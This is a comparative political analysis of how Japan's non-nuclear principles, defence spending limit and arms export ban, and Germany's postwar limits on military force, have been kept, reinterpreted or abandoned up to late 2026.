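Eisaku Sato became prime minister in November 1964, weeks after China's first nuclear test. That winter he told the American ambassador privately that it was only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons if others had them. But on 11 December 1967 he told a Diet committee that Japan would not possess or produce nuclear weapons, or permit their introduction, in a statement that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs still publishes. Opposition members had been asking whether the United States would keep nuclear weapons on the Pacific islands it was about to hand back.

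When Sato repeated the principles in 1968, someone in the chamber shouted that he was lying, according to minutes quoted in Umebayashi's *Global Nuclear Disarmament and Northeast Asia Security* (2004). Sato presented the principles as one of four pillars of nuclear policy. Another was reliance on the American nuclear deterrent, so the promise was premised on American nuclear protection from the beginning.

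The lower house endorsed the principles on 24 November 1971. Sato's party wanted opposition members to attend the vote on the return of Okinawa, and the resolution was one of the concessions it made to get them there. Until then the principles had only been government policy, as *Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'* notes in Japan Press Weekly, a Communist Party outlet. Further resolutions followed until 1982. But a Diet resolution is not a law, and a cabinet can depart from one without asking the Diet to repeal it.

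Japan's laws and treaties back only part of its non-nuclear principles. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Japan ratified in 1976, forbids it to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Neither prohibits American ships from carrying nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. The ban on introducing them is only a policy, and Japanese governments were already allowing breaches when Sato announced it.

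The arrangement dates from 1960, when Japan and the United States revised their security treaty. The United States agreed to consult Japan before making major changes to its forces' equipment there, including introducing nuclear weapons. According to a 2022 note on the principles from Katsuya Okada's website, the two governments also recorded confidentially that this would not affect existing procedures for American ships entering Japanese waters and ports. The United States concluded that nuclear-armed ships could visit without consultation, but Japanese ministers told the Diet that such visits counted as introducing nuclear weapons.

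Ambassador Edwin Reischauer explained the American interpretation to Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira in 1963. Japan neither protested nor changed what it told the Diet. Ministers argued that no nuclear weapons could have entered Japan because Washington had never asked for consultation. They kept saying this even after Reischauer described the arrangement to a newspaper in 1981. Kiichi Miyazawa, a former prime minister, later told interviewers that "I don't know" was the only possible answer, although he did know, according to a paper from NIDS, the defence ministry's research institute.

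The denials ended after the LDP lost power in 2009. Okada, the new foreign minister, ordered an inquiry. The Foreign Ministry's investigators (2010) searched 4,423 files and found two apparent copies of the 1960 record, but thought the two governments had probably misunderstood each other. A panel of academics concluded instead that both sides had deliberately left the question vague so that the ships could come and Japan could deny it (Tanaka, 2010, *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift*). The panel also found that official explanations had included lies throughout.

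The panel regretted that many key papers were missing. A former head of the ministry's treaties bureau testified that he had left his successor 58 documents in five red file boxes, according to The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010).

The Heritage Foundation's *Politics of Well-Known Japanese "Secrets" Risk American Nuclear Umbrella* recounts officials' fear that strict consultation would keep all American ships away and endanger the alliance. Washington suspended its treaty obligations to defend New Zealand after that country refused a visit by a nuclear-capable destroyer in 1985, which suggests that the fear was reasonable. Secrecy let Japanese leaders avoid both that risk and the political damage of openly breaking their promise. Ministers' statements made it appear that Japan was keeping it.

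By 2010 the arrangement had little practical effect, because the United States had announced in 1991 that it would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Okada said Japan would uphold the principles, but on 17 March a Communist member, Akira Kasai, pressed him about emergencies. Okada replied that if Japan's security ever depended on a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed ship, the government of the day would have to stake its survival on the decision and explain it to the public. All later governments have maintained that position.

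### The emergency exception of 2026

Takaichi's government is considering adding the substance of Okada's answer to the National Security Strategy. The current strategy, from 2022, commits Japan to the three principles and includes no exception. Takaichi, then a minister, asked during its drafting for "uphold" to be deleted from that commitment, according to a *Sankei Shimbun* report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). In a 2024 book, she called the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan unrealistic.

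Her government has been more careful in public. In December 2025 an unnamed senior official said Japan should possess nuclear weapons. The chief cabinet secretary responded that the government was "firmly maintaining" the principles "as a policy" and ruled out hosting American weapons under a nuclear-sharing arrangement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Reaffirms Commitment to Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2025).

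In June 2026 the LDP's coalition partner, the JIP, openly called for a "realistic review" of the ban on introducing nuclear weapons into Japan. The LDP's own proposal that month did not mention the principles. A JIP source told the *Mainichi Shimbun* that the prime minister's office had asked the party to "go a step further" because the LDP could not bring itself to say certain things (relayed in Xinhua, *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review*, 2026). If the source is right, Takaichi was using the JIP to call for a change she already wanted.

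In November the government was leaning towards keeping the principles but adding an exception for emergencies, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The cabinet had not adopted the revised strategy as of 6 December 2026, but Brookings' *Japan's national security* expects it to do so before the end of the month. In a broadcast discussion that day, the LDP's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said only that an exception had not been ruled out, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026).

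How much the exception would change depends partly on its wording. Okada spoke of a temporary port call, but an exception for the "entry" of nuclear weapons could also cover aircraft, or even storage on land. A prime minister relying on Okada's answer would openly depart from the principles and risk the government's survival. Under a written exception, the same decision would be official policy, so the government would probably face a smaller political penalty for it.

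The cabinet can adopt the strategy without a vote in the Diet. The disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026), in a newsletter arguing that Japan should join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, objects that a single administration should not change principles that the Diet has repeatedly endorsed. He notes that the government's expert panel planned to report only in December and the Diet session was due to end on the 12th, which left almost no time for debate.

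### From a 1 per cent ceiling to a 2 per cent target

In November 1976 Takeo Miki's cabinet decided that yearly defence spending should not exceed about 1 per cent of gross national product "for the time being". Relations between the superpowers were fairly calm, and voters wanted to know where Japan's rearmament would stop. The ceiling reassured them without requiring cuts, since spending was already below it.

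Yasuhiro Nakasone's cabinet ended the limit ten years later, during the Soviet build-up in the Pacific and under American pressure to spend more. Its 1987 budget came to 1.004 per cent. The cabinet then replaced the annual ceiling with a cap on total spending over a five-year programme. In The Diplomat (2022), Shimada, a former defence official, says such programmes were originally meant mainly to restrain spending.

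Spending nevertheless stayed near 1 per cent for another thirty-five years. At first this was partly luck. The economy was booming, so the defence budget could grow quickly without taking a larger share, and then the Cold War ended. After the boom collapsed, public debt rose and the finance ministry resisted increases. The old limit strengthened the ministry's position, because anyone who wanted more had to explain why Japan should exceed a familiar figure. Abe told the Diet in 2017 that no 1 per cent limit existed, but his budgets stayed close to it. Even in 2022, *Japan's Transformational National Security Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, described Japan as discarding an informal cap in place since 1976.

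American protection also made low spending safer. Still, Japan's military spending barely changed as a share of GDP between 1990 and 2020, while China's military budget grew roughly tenfold and North Korea tested six nuclear weapons. That is hard to explain if restraint depends only on the level of threat. Habit and a tight budget seem to have kept spending low long after the formal limit ended.

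Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed this within a year. In December 2022 Kishida's cabinet set a target of 2 per cent by fiscal 2027. *Japan's Shift to a More Robust Self-Defense Policy* (Tatsumi, 2023) counts the war as one factor in the broader shift. The increase was smaller than it looked, because the target included coast guard, research and infrastructure spending that the old measure had left out. Takaichi's government met the target in fiscal 2025, two years early, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike* (2026), which cites Kyodo.

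Ministers are now arguing over defense spending for the five years from fiscal 2027. The figures below come from two Jiji Press reports, *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (2026) and *Pentagon Official Calls for Higher Japan Defense Spending* (2026). The last row is a rough calculation that assumes annual GDP of 650 to 700 trillion yen.

| Five-year spending | Trillion yen |
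|---|---|
| Current programme, fiscal 2023–2027 | 43 |
| Finance ministry's proposal | 50 to just under 60 |
| Government's initial figure | About 60 |
| Figure under consideration on 5 December | Up to 70 |
| Defence ministry's request | 70 to 80 |
| American request to allies, 3.5 per cent of GDP | About 115 to 120 |

Takaichi has yet to decide. Some officials propose raising the total by counting more coast guard and economic-security spending. This broader definition of defence would help Japan look like a generous ally, after a narrow one helped it look restrained in 1976.

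### Arms exports

In April 1967 Sato told the Diet that Japan would not export arms to communist countries, countries under a United Nations arms embargo, or countries involved in or likely to enter a conflict. In February 1976 Miki's government added that Japan would "refrain" from exporting arms anywhere else. Together the statements amounted to a near-total ban, though it was government policy rather than law. Exporters needed a licence under the foreign trade act, and the government stopped granting licences for weapons.

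Nakasone's government made the first exception in 1983, allowing the transfer of military technology to the United States at Washington's request. Others followed one at a time, including exceptions for missile defence and peacekeeping equipment. By 2011 Japan risked missing out on the multinational projects that develop most advanced aircraft, and the Democratic Party of Japan government, then the LDP's main rival, approved a general exception for joint development.

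Abe's cabinet replaced the ban in April 2014, sixteen months after he took office. The new rules kept the name "Three Principles" but allowed exports that served Japan's security, subject to screening. They still generally limited finished equipment to rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. Few sales followed, partly because Japanese manufacturers had never had to compete abroad.

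In December 2023 Kishida's cabinet allowed Japan to export weapons made under foreign licence to the country that owned the design. It immediately approved exports of Patriot missiles to the United States, whose stocks had run down as it armed Ukraine. Three months later the cabinet agreed to let Japan export the fighter it is developing with Britain and Italy. Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner, insisted that the cabinet approve each sale separately and exclude countries where fighting was under way.

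Komeito left the coalition in October 2025, and the LDP and the JIP agreed to scrap the five categories. In April 2026, fifty years after Miki's ban, the cabinet allowed the export of lethal weapons in principle. The preamble to the export rules still mentions Japan's policy of not becoming a military power that threatens others and of observing the non-nuclear principles. The government is now considering deleting both points, according to an *Asahi Shimbun* report relayed by Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). A government source told the *Asahi* that the preamble dated from the coalition with Komeito and no longer matched the push for exports. A separate Kyodo report, summarised in Kommersant's *Kyodo* (2026), links the plan to joint weapons development with allies.

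### What constitutional rank added

| Restraint | Who could change it | How long it took | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on introducing nuclear weapons, 1967 | The cabinet, despite Diet resolutions | Breached in secret from the start; written exception under discussion after 59 years | The alliance in 1960; rising threats and a willing prime minister in 2026 |
| 1 per cent spending limit, 1976 | The cabinet, though the Diet votes on each budget | 10 years on paper, 46 in practice | The Soviet build-up and American pressure; later the war in Ukraine |
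| Near-total arms export ban, 1976 | The cabinet | First exception after 7 years, replacement after 38, lethal exports after 50 | American requests, the cost of developing weapons alone, Komeito's departure |

The legal rank of these restraints is a poor guide to how long they influenced what Japan did. The spending limit was only a cabinet decision, but its effects outlasted its repeal by decades. Over the same period, cabinets reinterpreted Article 9 of the constitution several times. Rank did affect how cabinets changed the restraints. They reinterpreted Article 9 because they could not rewrite it alone, but they could openly replace the spending and export rules.

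Even with that freedom, governments often made exceptions to the policies and kept their names. For almost thirty years they added exemptions to the export ban rather than repeal it. Mahoney and Thelen expect this kind of layering where vetoes are strong. The cabinet faced no formal veto here, but public opinion, and later Komeito, seem to have had a similar effect.

Komeito's departure from the coalition shows more clearly that a constitutional limit is harder to remove than a cabinet policy. Within about a year, the cabinet had allowed lethal arms exports and begun considering an exception to the non-nuclear principles, while an amendment to Article 9 still lacked the votes to pass the upper house. Komeito's departure doesn't fully explain the cabinet's actions, because Takaichi, who had become LDP leader just before, wanted these changes herself. A more cautious leader might have moved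 slowly even without Komeito in the coalition.

### Deterrence and the cost of exceptions

Supporters of these changes argue that the old limits had become dangerous. More money buys missiles, ammunition stocks and hardened bases, which would make Japan harder to attack. This argument is strong for spending, and higher spending hardly broke a promise, since Miki's cabinet adopted the ceiling only "for the time being" and Nakasone's openly ended it. Arms exports do less to deter an attack directly. They can keep Japanese arms factories running and equip partners such as Australia and the Philippines, but Japan has abandoned its 1976 promise not to sell weapons.

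The deterrence case for the nuclear exception concerns a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States is developing for submarines. According to the *Mainichi* report on the JIP's proposal, the missile has an estimated range of 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres and is expected to be deployed after 2032. Submarines carrying it might visit Yokosuka, the American naval base near Tokyo. If Japan seemed likely to refuse them in a crisis, an enemy might doubt the American nuclear guarantee. Former Japanese and American commanders discussed how to make that guarantee more effective at a 2025 meeting organised by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. One of the Japanese participants, Sadamasa Oue, now advises Takaichi on security.

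But a submarine can fire such a missile from the open sea, and Okada's answer already allows a government to let such a submarine in during an emergency. Many LDP members who work on defence see little practical value in the change, according to the *Sankei* report. A foreign ministry official quoted there thinks the risks outweigh the benefits because of how other countries would react. Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, argues in The Japan Times' *Deterrence can be enhanced without nonnuclear rule change, professor says* (2026) that the issue should stay out of the security documents.

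Advance permission could still help by letting the two militaries plan visits before a crisis. Critics worry that a written exception would weaken the promise. Tsuyoshi Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, told the broadcaster NCC Nagasaki (2026) that "exceptions gain force" once a government creates them. The history of the export ban supports his view. Because the missile is still years from deployment, the exception would add little to deterrence now, and it would make the only non-nuclear principle without legal backing easier to set aside.

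## Germany's postwar limits on the use of force

West Germany rearmed openly. Its parliament, the Bundestag, amended the constitution in 1954 and 1956 to provide for armed forces, whereas Japan's cabinets reinterpreted a clause that forbids them. German restraint therefore consisted of at least four separate limits rather than a ban on having an army. Some of these limits have lasted much better than others.

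### Four separate limits

Germany's highest-ranking limits on the use of force are in its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. Article 26 makes it unconstitutional to prepare a war of aggression and requires the federal government's permission to make, transport or market weapons of war. Article 87a provides for armed forces "for purposes of defence" and allows other uses only where the Basic Law expressly permits them. The Bundestag added this restriction on other uses in 1968, in a package of laws on domestic emergencies. For a quarter of a century, no court had to decide what it meant for missions abroad.

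West Germany's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons began as one of the conditions for joining the Western alliance. In October 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that the country would not manufacture them on its territory. The following year the Western powers ended the occupation, and West Germany joined NATO. The declaration did not cover possession, or manufacture in another country. By Adenauer's account, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told him straight away that the promise would hold only while circumstances stayed the same. Within four years the government was hedging. In 1957 and 1958 Adenauer's defence minister negotiated with France and Italy about producing nuclear weapons together outside Germany, until Charles de Gaulle ended the project.

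Later treaties closed the gaps. West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Before unification in 1990, the two German states signed the Two Plus Four Treaty with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (UK Treaty Series, 1991) records that both German states again promised not to make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also records a West German pledge to cut the united country's forces to 370,000. Both promises are German declarations, of which the four powers only "take note". They resemble the statements by which France bound itself to stop atmospheric testing, except that Germany received full sovereignty in return.

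The other two limits were practices. West Germany did not send soldiers to fight abroad, and governments of every party held that the Basic Law allowed only defensive operations. The country was also reluctant to send arms into conflicts. Export guidelines ruled out most deliveries to countries at war, though since 2000 they have made an exception for states defending themselves under the UN Charter. This reluctance was always selective, since Germany was one of the world's larger arms exporters.

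### A heavily armed country that stayed at home

Germany gained its reputation for military weakness after the Cold War. The figures below come from Möhring's *Bundeswehr* (2026), Harsch's *From Restraint to Readiness?* (2025) and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Reading Germany's Rearmament*.

| Period | Active soldiers | Defence spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1980s | About 500,000 at the peak | 2.5 to 3 per cent |
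| 2014 | About 178,000 | Between 1 and 1.5 per cent |
| 2025–26 | 184,000 (October 2025) | 2.4 per cent (2026) |
| Plan for 2035 | At least 260,000 | 3.5 per cent |

In the 1980s West Germany spent two to three times as large a share of its output on defence as Japan did. Its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, were NATO's strongest conventional force in Western Europe and would have faced much of the initial attack in a Soviet invasion. The country also hosted American nuclear weapons, which West German aircraft would have dropped in a war. West Germany limited where and with whom it would fight, but it kept a very large army because the threat was on its border.

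The decline began when that threat disappeared, and spending fell to about 1.3 per cent of GDP by 2001. The 370,000-troop ceiling soon stopped constraining governments, because they cut the Bundeswehr to less than half that size for their own reasons. No German government has yet wanted to exceed the ceiling, so its survival is weak evidence of durability.

### The 1994 judgment

Helmut Kohl's government began sending soldiers abroad before it was clear whether the law allowed it. By 1993 German sailors were monitoring the embargo against Serbia, German airmen were flying on NATO radar aircraft over Bosnia, and German troops were in Somalia with the United Nations. The opposition Social Democrats took the government to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Free Democrats did too, even though they were part of the government, because they wanted a ruling to clarify the law.

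Wiegandt (1995) reports in *Germany's International Integration* that the court, in an interim ruling in April 1993, let the flights continue by five votes to three, partly because Germans made up more than 30 per cent of the crews and the mission depended on them. In another interim ruling that June, the court unanimously ordered the government to get the Bundestag's approval before continuing in Somalia.

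Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave its final judgment on 12 July 1994. The headnotes, translated in GHDI's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994), begin with Article 24 of the Basic Law, which lets Germany join a "system of mutual collective security". The judges reasoned that permission to join such a system also covers carrying out the duties that typically come with membership, which can be military. The United Nations clearly qualified, and the court held that NATO did too, because a defensive alliance can count as such a system if it is strictly committed to keeping the peace.

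The remaining issue was Article 87a's requirement of express permission, since Article 24 does not mention soldiers. The court held that Article 87a was no obstacle. Article 24 had been in the Basic Law since 1949, and the legislators of 1968 had been thinking about the use of troops inside Germany. In the court's view, they had not meant to remove a power that the constitution already contained.

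The judges then required the government to get the Bundestag's approval for any armed deployment, normally in advance, even when fulfilling a duty to its allies. The court derived this requirement, which the Basic Law does not spell out, from constitutional tradition. The Weimar constitution of 1919 required a parliamentary decision to declare war, and the Basic Law contained a similar clause from 1956 until 1968. The judges did not think the clause's repeal was meant to end parliamentary control. In imminent danger the government may send troops first, but it must seek approval immediately and withdraw them if the Bundestag refuses. Kohl's government had violated the constitution by not seeking approval, even though the constitution permitted missions of that kind.

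The court split four to four on one point. Half the judges thought NATO had in effect rewritten its treaty by taking on peacekeeping outside its members' territory, and that the Bundestag should have approved the change. The other half thought the parties could adapt a treaty by interpreting it. Under the court's rules a tie means no violation, so the government won.

Wiegandt criticises this reinterpretation because he thinks the court ignored the clear wording of Article 87a and the broad consensus behind it in 1968. The main parties had already drafted amendments to settle the question, but passing one would have required a two-thirds majority, and so the opposition's agreement. After the judgment, a government needed only its own majority. Wiegandt expected approval to come easily, because a government that lost such a vote would usually have lost parliament's confidence too.

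Few politicians complained about the court's ruling, which allowed the government's missions and gave the opposition a permanent say in them. The Independent reported that Kohl was "very satisfied" and that the Social Democrats called the ruling an "important success" for parliamentary control.

Wiegandt was right about the votes, since the Bundestag has never refused a government's request to send troops. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder doubted that his own coalition would support joining the American campaign after the September 11 attacks, so he tied the deployment to a vote of confidence and won with two votes more than he needed.

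Still, the requirement for parliamentary approval constrains governments in ways that the vote counts don't show. Each mandate states the task, the area, the maximum number of troops and an end date, usually a year away. A 2005 law set the procedure for approval. In 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that Schröder's government should have sought approval for German crews on surveillance flights over Turkey during the Iraq war. The court had created parliament's power to block deployments and then upheld it against the government, whereas Japan's courts have never stopped a deployment.

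### Kosovo and two lessons from the same war

The judgment made it legal to fight abroad, but politicians still had to persuade themselves that it was acceptable. Eva Johais describes how they did so in *Soldiering in Germany* (2025). Postwar Germans drew two maxims from the Nazi past, "never again war" and "never again Auschwitz". For decades both were reasons not to fight, because the danger people had in mind was German aggression. The maxims came into conflict in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. If soldiers could stop a genocide, a country that had committed one might have a duty to send them. In the Bundestag debates that December, this argument outweighed military self-restraint, and Germany sent troops to help keep the peace in Bosnia.

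Kosovo was a harder case because NATO planned to bomb Yugoslavia without authorisation from the UN Security Council. The Bundestag approved German participation in October 1998, by 500 votes to 62. In March 1999 German aircraft flew the country's first combat missions since 1945, under a government of Social Democrats and Greens, the two parties with the closest ties to the peace movement. Foreign Minister Joschka Fischer, a Green, invoked both maxims to defend the war at a party congress that May, and the congress backed him.

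The Auschwitz argument seems to have been more than a cover for alliance politics, since Fischer had been making it since 1995, when he was in opposition and it mostly brought him trouble within his party. Still, the new government was under heavy American pressure and wanted to show that it was reliable. The episode also complicates the cultural explanation of restraint, because the same memory of the Nazi past supported both staying out and intervening. Knowing that a country has an antimilitarist culture therefore does not tell us what it will do in a particular crisis.

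Germany's deployment to Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 then tested how much fighting the public would accept. Governments had given up the practice of not fighting abroad but still avoided the word "war", and politicians long presented the mission as reconstruction. On Good Friday 2010, German soldiers fought their first prolonged battle since the Second World War. Johais recounts that when the defence minister afterwards described conditions as "war-like", some members of the Bundestag objected even to that term.

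### Libya and Crimea

On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's army was closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi. Germany abstained, along with Russia, China, India and Brazil, while the United States, Britain and France voted in favour. Germany then withdrew its ships from NATO operations in the Mediterranean.

No law required Germany to abstain on the Libya resolution. The resolution gave Germany firmer legal ground than it had had over Kosovo, and the prospect of a massacre fitted Fischer's argument for using force there. But Angela Merkel's government doubted that air strikes would work, and an important state election was ten days away. Abstaining also carried little risk, since Libya did not threaten Germany and other countries were willing to do the bombing. The decision shows that restraint could outlast its legal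 basis, but it provides much less evidence about whether restraint would last if Germany were in danger.

That test began in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and started a war in eastern Ukraine. Germany backed sanctions, sent troops to lead a NATO battlegroup in Lithuania from 2017, and made defending the country and its allies a core task of the Bundeswehr again. But it refused to arm Ukraine, and its defence spending stayed well below the 2 per cent of GDP that NATO members had agreed in 2014 to move towards within ten years. Merkel's government also supported a second gas pipeline from Russia.

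The same government that refused to arm Ukraine sent rifles and anti-tank missiles to Kurdish forces fighting Islamic State in Iraq in September 2014, so the refusal did not reflect a fixed rule. Harsch argues that Germany's culture of restraint is real, but that leaders also used it as a reason to refuse allies' requests and put off expensive purchases. The years after Russia annexed Crimea fit his argument well, because cheap gas and low military spending were popular, American protection seemed secure, and war on German territory seemed remote.

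### After February 2022

In January 2022, as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, Germany offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets. On 26 February, two days after the invasion, it promised 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 anti-aircraft missiles. The next day Chancellor Olaf Scholz told the Bundestag that the world had reached a *Zeitenwende*, a turning point, and announced a special fund of €100 billion for the Bundeswehr.

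Heavier weapons followed slowly and with much argument. Chatham House's *Germany rearms* (2026) cites the Leopard 2 tanks, which Berlin agreed to send in January 2023, in step with Washington, after prolonged negotiation. Scholz never agreed to send Taurus cruise missiles, which could strike deep inside Russia. Even so, Johais counts Germany as Ukraine's strongest European supporter, with military aid worth 18.81 billion dollars by June 2025. The export guidelines already contained a self-defence exception, which governments had chosen not to use for Ukraine until 2022, so the change in policy did not require new guidelines.

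The special fund did require a constitutional amendment, because of a limit on borrowing rather than any pacifist provision. Since 2009 the Basic Law has had a "debt brake" that limits new federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of GDP in normal years, and this fiscal rule had come to restrain the military as well. In June 2022 the Bundestag added a paragraph to Article 87a that exempts the €100 billion from the limit. Amending the Basic Law requires a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, but no referendum, so it is far easier than amending Japan's constitution when the main parties agree.

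The fund was a one-off sum that the Bundeswehr will have spent by 2027. In March 2025 the Bundestag amended Articles 109 and 115 to permanently exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the borrowing limit. The exemption also covers civil defence, the intelligence services, the protection of computer systems and aid to states under unlawful attack, and it has no upper limit. For example, if GDP is €4,500 billion and this spending comes to €110 billion, the first €45 billion falls under the ordinary rules and the government may borrow the other €65 billion.

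Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, used the timing of the vote to avoid a possible veto. He had won the election of 23 February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. In the new Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left party would together hold more than a third of the seats and could have blocked an amendment. Merz therefore recalled the outgoing Bundestag, which passed the change on 18 March, a week before the new one met, with about two dozen votes to spare. Shinzo Abe had also got around institutional opposition, in his case by replacing the head of an obstructive office.

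American behaviour seems to have mattered more to this decision than Russian behaviour. Russia had been at war in Ukraine for three years by then, whereas Donald Trump had only recently returned to office and was openly questioning the alliance. According to Möhring, this break is why much of the political spectrum was ready to abandon German fiscal instincts. We would also expect this response if restraint depends on an ally's protection.

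### Soldiers, strategy and the 2027 budget

Germany has found it easier to fund its military than to recruit for it. On 5 December 2025 the Bundestag passed a military service law by 323 votes to 272. Since January 2026, the state has sent Germans turning 18 a questionnaire about their willingness and fitness to serve, which men must answer and women may. Service remains voluntary, but if too few people volunteer, the Bundestag can introduce a draft, with a lottery if only some of those eligible are needed. The obstacle to a draft is political rather than constitutional, because Article 12a of the Basic Law has long permitted conscription for men, which Germany suspended in 2011.

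Germany's first formal military strategy followed on 22 April 2026. It identifies Russia as the most immediate threat and sets out three phases: readiness as quickly as possible and by 2029, much greater capability by 2035, and technological superiority by 2039. It calls for at least 460,000 troops, including 200,000 reservists. If reservists count only when called up, the peacetime force would still be well below the 1990 ceiling. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the active force has stayed around 180,000 for years despite repeated growth targets, and that a substantial share of recruits leave within six months. It describes the strategy as the largest step in a series of documents going back to 2016.

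On 27 November 2026 the Bundestag approved the budget for 2027. Total spending will be €555.94 billion (Hausding 2026, *Ausgaben von 555,94 Milliarden Euro für 2027 geplant*), and borrowing will reach €210 billion (Euronews 2026, *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn*). Defence spending is set to reach €139.4 billion, the most since the end of the Cold War (Hausding 2026, *Deutlicher Anstieg bei den Verteidigungsausgaben*). El Imparcial's *Alemania aprueba un presupuesto récord para 2027* puts the rise at 32 per cent, but it is 29 per cent when measured against the roughly €108 billion that the Foreign Policy Research Institute gives for 2026. Defence will take about 3 per cent of GDP, as it did in the 1980s.

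Germany is also stationing an armoured brigade of about 4,800 soldiers in Lithuania. The brigade should be complete in 2027 and is the first German combat brigade with a permanent base abroad.

### What still holds

| Limit | Who can change it | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on preparing a war of aggression | Two thirds of both chambers | Kept |
| Forces for defence only, unless expressly permitted | Two thirds of both chambers, or the Constitutional Court by interpretation | Narrowed in 1994 |
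| Bundestag's consent to deployments | The same | Kept since the court established it |
| Renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Germany cannot lawfully end it alone | Kept, and stricter than in 1954 |
| Ceiling of 370,000 troops | The same | Kept, but not yet tested |
| Not fighting abroad | Government and Bundestag | Abandoned in the 1990s |
| Not arming countries at war | Government | Abandoned for Ukraine, still applied in some cases |

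Germany still requires parliament to approve armed deployments, even as it rearms. Stationing the brigade in Lithuania did not need a mandate, because German governments do not treat a peacetime base in an allied country as an armed deployment. Sending the brigade into battle would need one, unless parliament had already declared that Germany was under attack. In an emergency, the 1994 judgment lets the government send troops before parliament votes, which reduces the risk of delay that might worry allies. It is hard to imagine the Bundestag then ordering soldiers to withdraw from an ally under attack.

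Germany is still sometimes reluctant to export arms, but its governments now decide case by case. In August 2025 Merz stopped approving exports of weapons that Israel could use in Gaza, and he lifted the restriction that November, after a ceasefire.

Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons is under more discussion than at any time since the 1960s. Just before the 2025 election, Merz said that Germany should talk to France and Britain about extending their nuclear protection, in case the American guarantee weakened. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he disclosed that he had begun confidential talks with French President Emmanuel Macron and said that Germany would keep to its legal obligations. In March, Macron offered several allies, including Germany, a part in French nuclear exercises and the possibility of temporarily hosting French nuclear-capable aircraft, but the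 French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

The 1990 Two Plus Four Treaty leaves Germany room to host French nuclear weapons in the west of the country, or probably to help pay for them, as long as it doesn't possess or control them. Germany could not share the decision to fire them, because it has renounced control of nuclear weapons. It also could not host them in the former East Germany, where the treaty bars nuclear weapons and foreign forces. To build its own bomb, Germany would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and break the Two Plus Four Treaty, which has no withdrawal clause. It would also have to repeal a German law that makes developing nuclear weapons a crime.

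Supporters of a European deterrent argue that relying entirely on Washington would be reckless. In a 2025 Bundeswehr survey that Möhring cites, only 41 per cent of Germans considered the United States a reliable partner, down more than 20 points in a year. Sceptics reply that France has only about 300 warheads, which it built to protect itself, and that the winner of its 2027 presidential election could withdraw the offer. Preparing for an American departure might also encourage one. Merz presents the French talks as an addition to NATO's arrangements, and Germany is buying American F-35 aircraft to carry the American bombs on its soil. So far, Germany has responded to the weaker American guarantee by looking for a second protector rather than a nuclear weapon of its own. It has not yet faced the harder test of keeping its renunciation without any credible protector.

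### Whether the culture changed

Scholars disagree about how far Germany's strategic culture, its lasting habits of thought about military force, has changed. Johais cites some who think that German politicians have modified or abandoned the country's role as a "civilian power", which relies on trade and diplomacy, and others who think that the *Zeitenwende* has failed to deliver. She thinks Scholz's speech began a continuing struggle over the use of force. Chatham House suggests that remembering the Nazi past may now require Germany to transform its restraint, which is close to what Fischer argued in 1999.

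Germany's rearmament is weaker evidence of cultural change than it looks. German antimilitarism, as Johais defines it, always accepted force in self-defence, and West Germany kept half a million soldiers while Soviet tanks were stationed in East Germany. Germany may hold the same beliefs now and be returning to Cold War levels of military spending because Russia is again invading its neighbours. Its spending after 1990 was unusually low, mostly because it had no enemy.

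Germany's decision to arm Ukraine is better evidence, because Germany had refused for eight years and the weapons do not directly defend German territory. Supporters used the argument made after Srebrenica, that a country with Germany's past must help to stop atrocities when diplomacy fails. But many of them still distinguish between "defensive" and "offensive" weapons, which makes little military sense and probably reflects the older reluctance.

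Opinion polls show a similar mixture, with much more support for higher defence spending than for leading Europe militarily or personally fighting. In a survey for the Körber Foundation in September 2025, 72 per cent of respondents thought it right to double defence spending over ten years, but 61 per cent did not want Germany to take a leading military role in Europe. In another poll, which Harsch cites, 38 per cent said they would definitely or probably take up arms to defend the country.

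German policy has changed a great deal since 2022, while the culture of restraint has changed mainly on helping others to fight. The biggest shifts followed Russia's invasion and Trump's return, which suggests that Germany was responding mainly to a greater threat and less certain American protection. Culture helps to explain why Germany delayed for eight years after Russia seized Crimea, and why it rearmed almost entirely within NATO. In January 2026, when European governments were discussing troops to secure a future ceasefire in Ukraine, Merz said Germany could contribute. He suggested basing its soldiers in NATO countries neighbouring Ukraine, and said the Bundestag would have to decide.

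## No-first-use pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India

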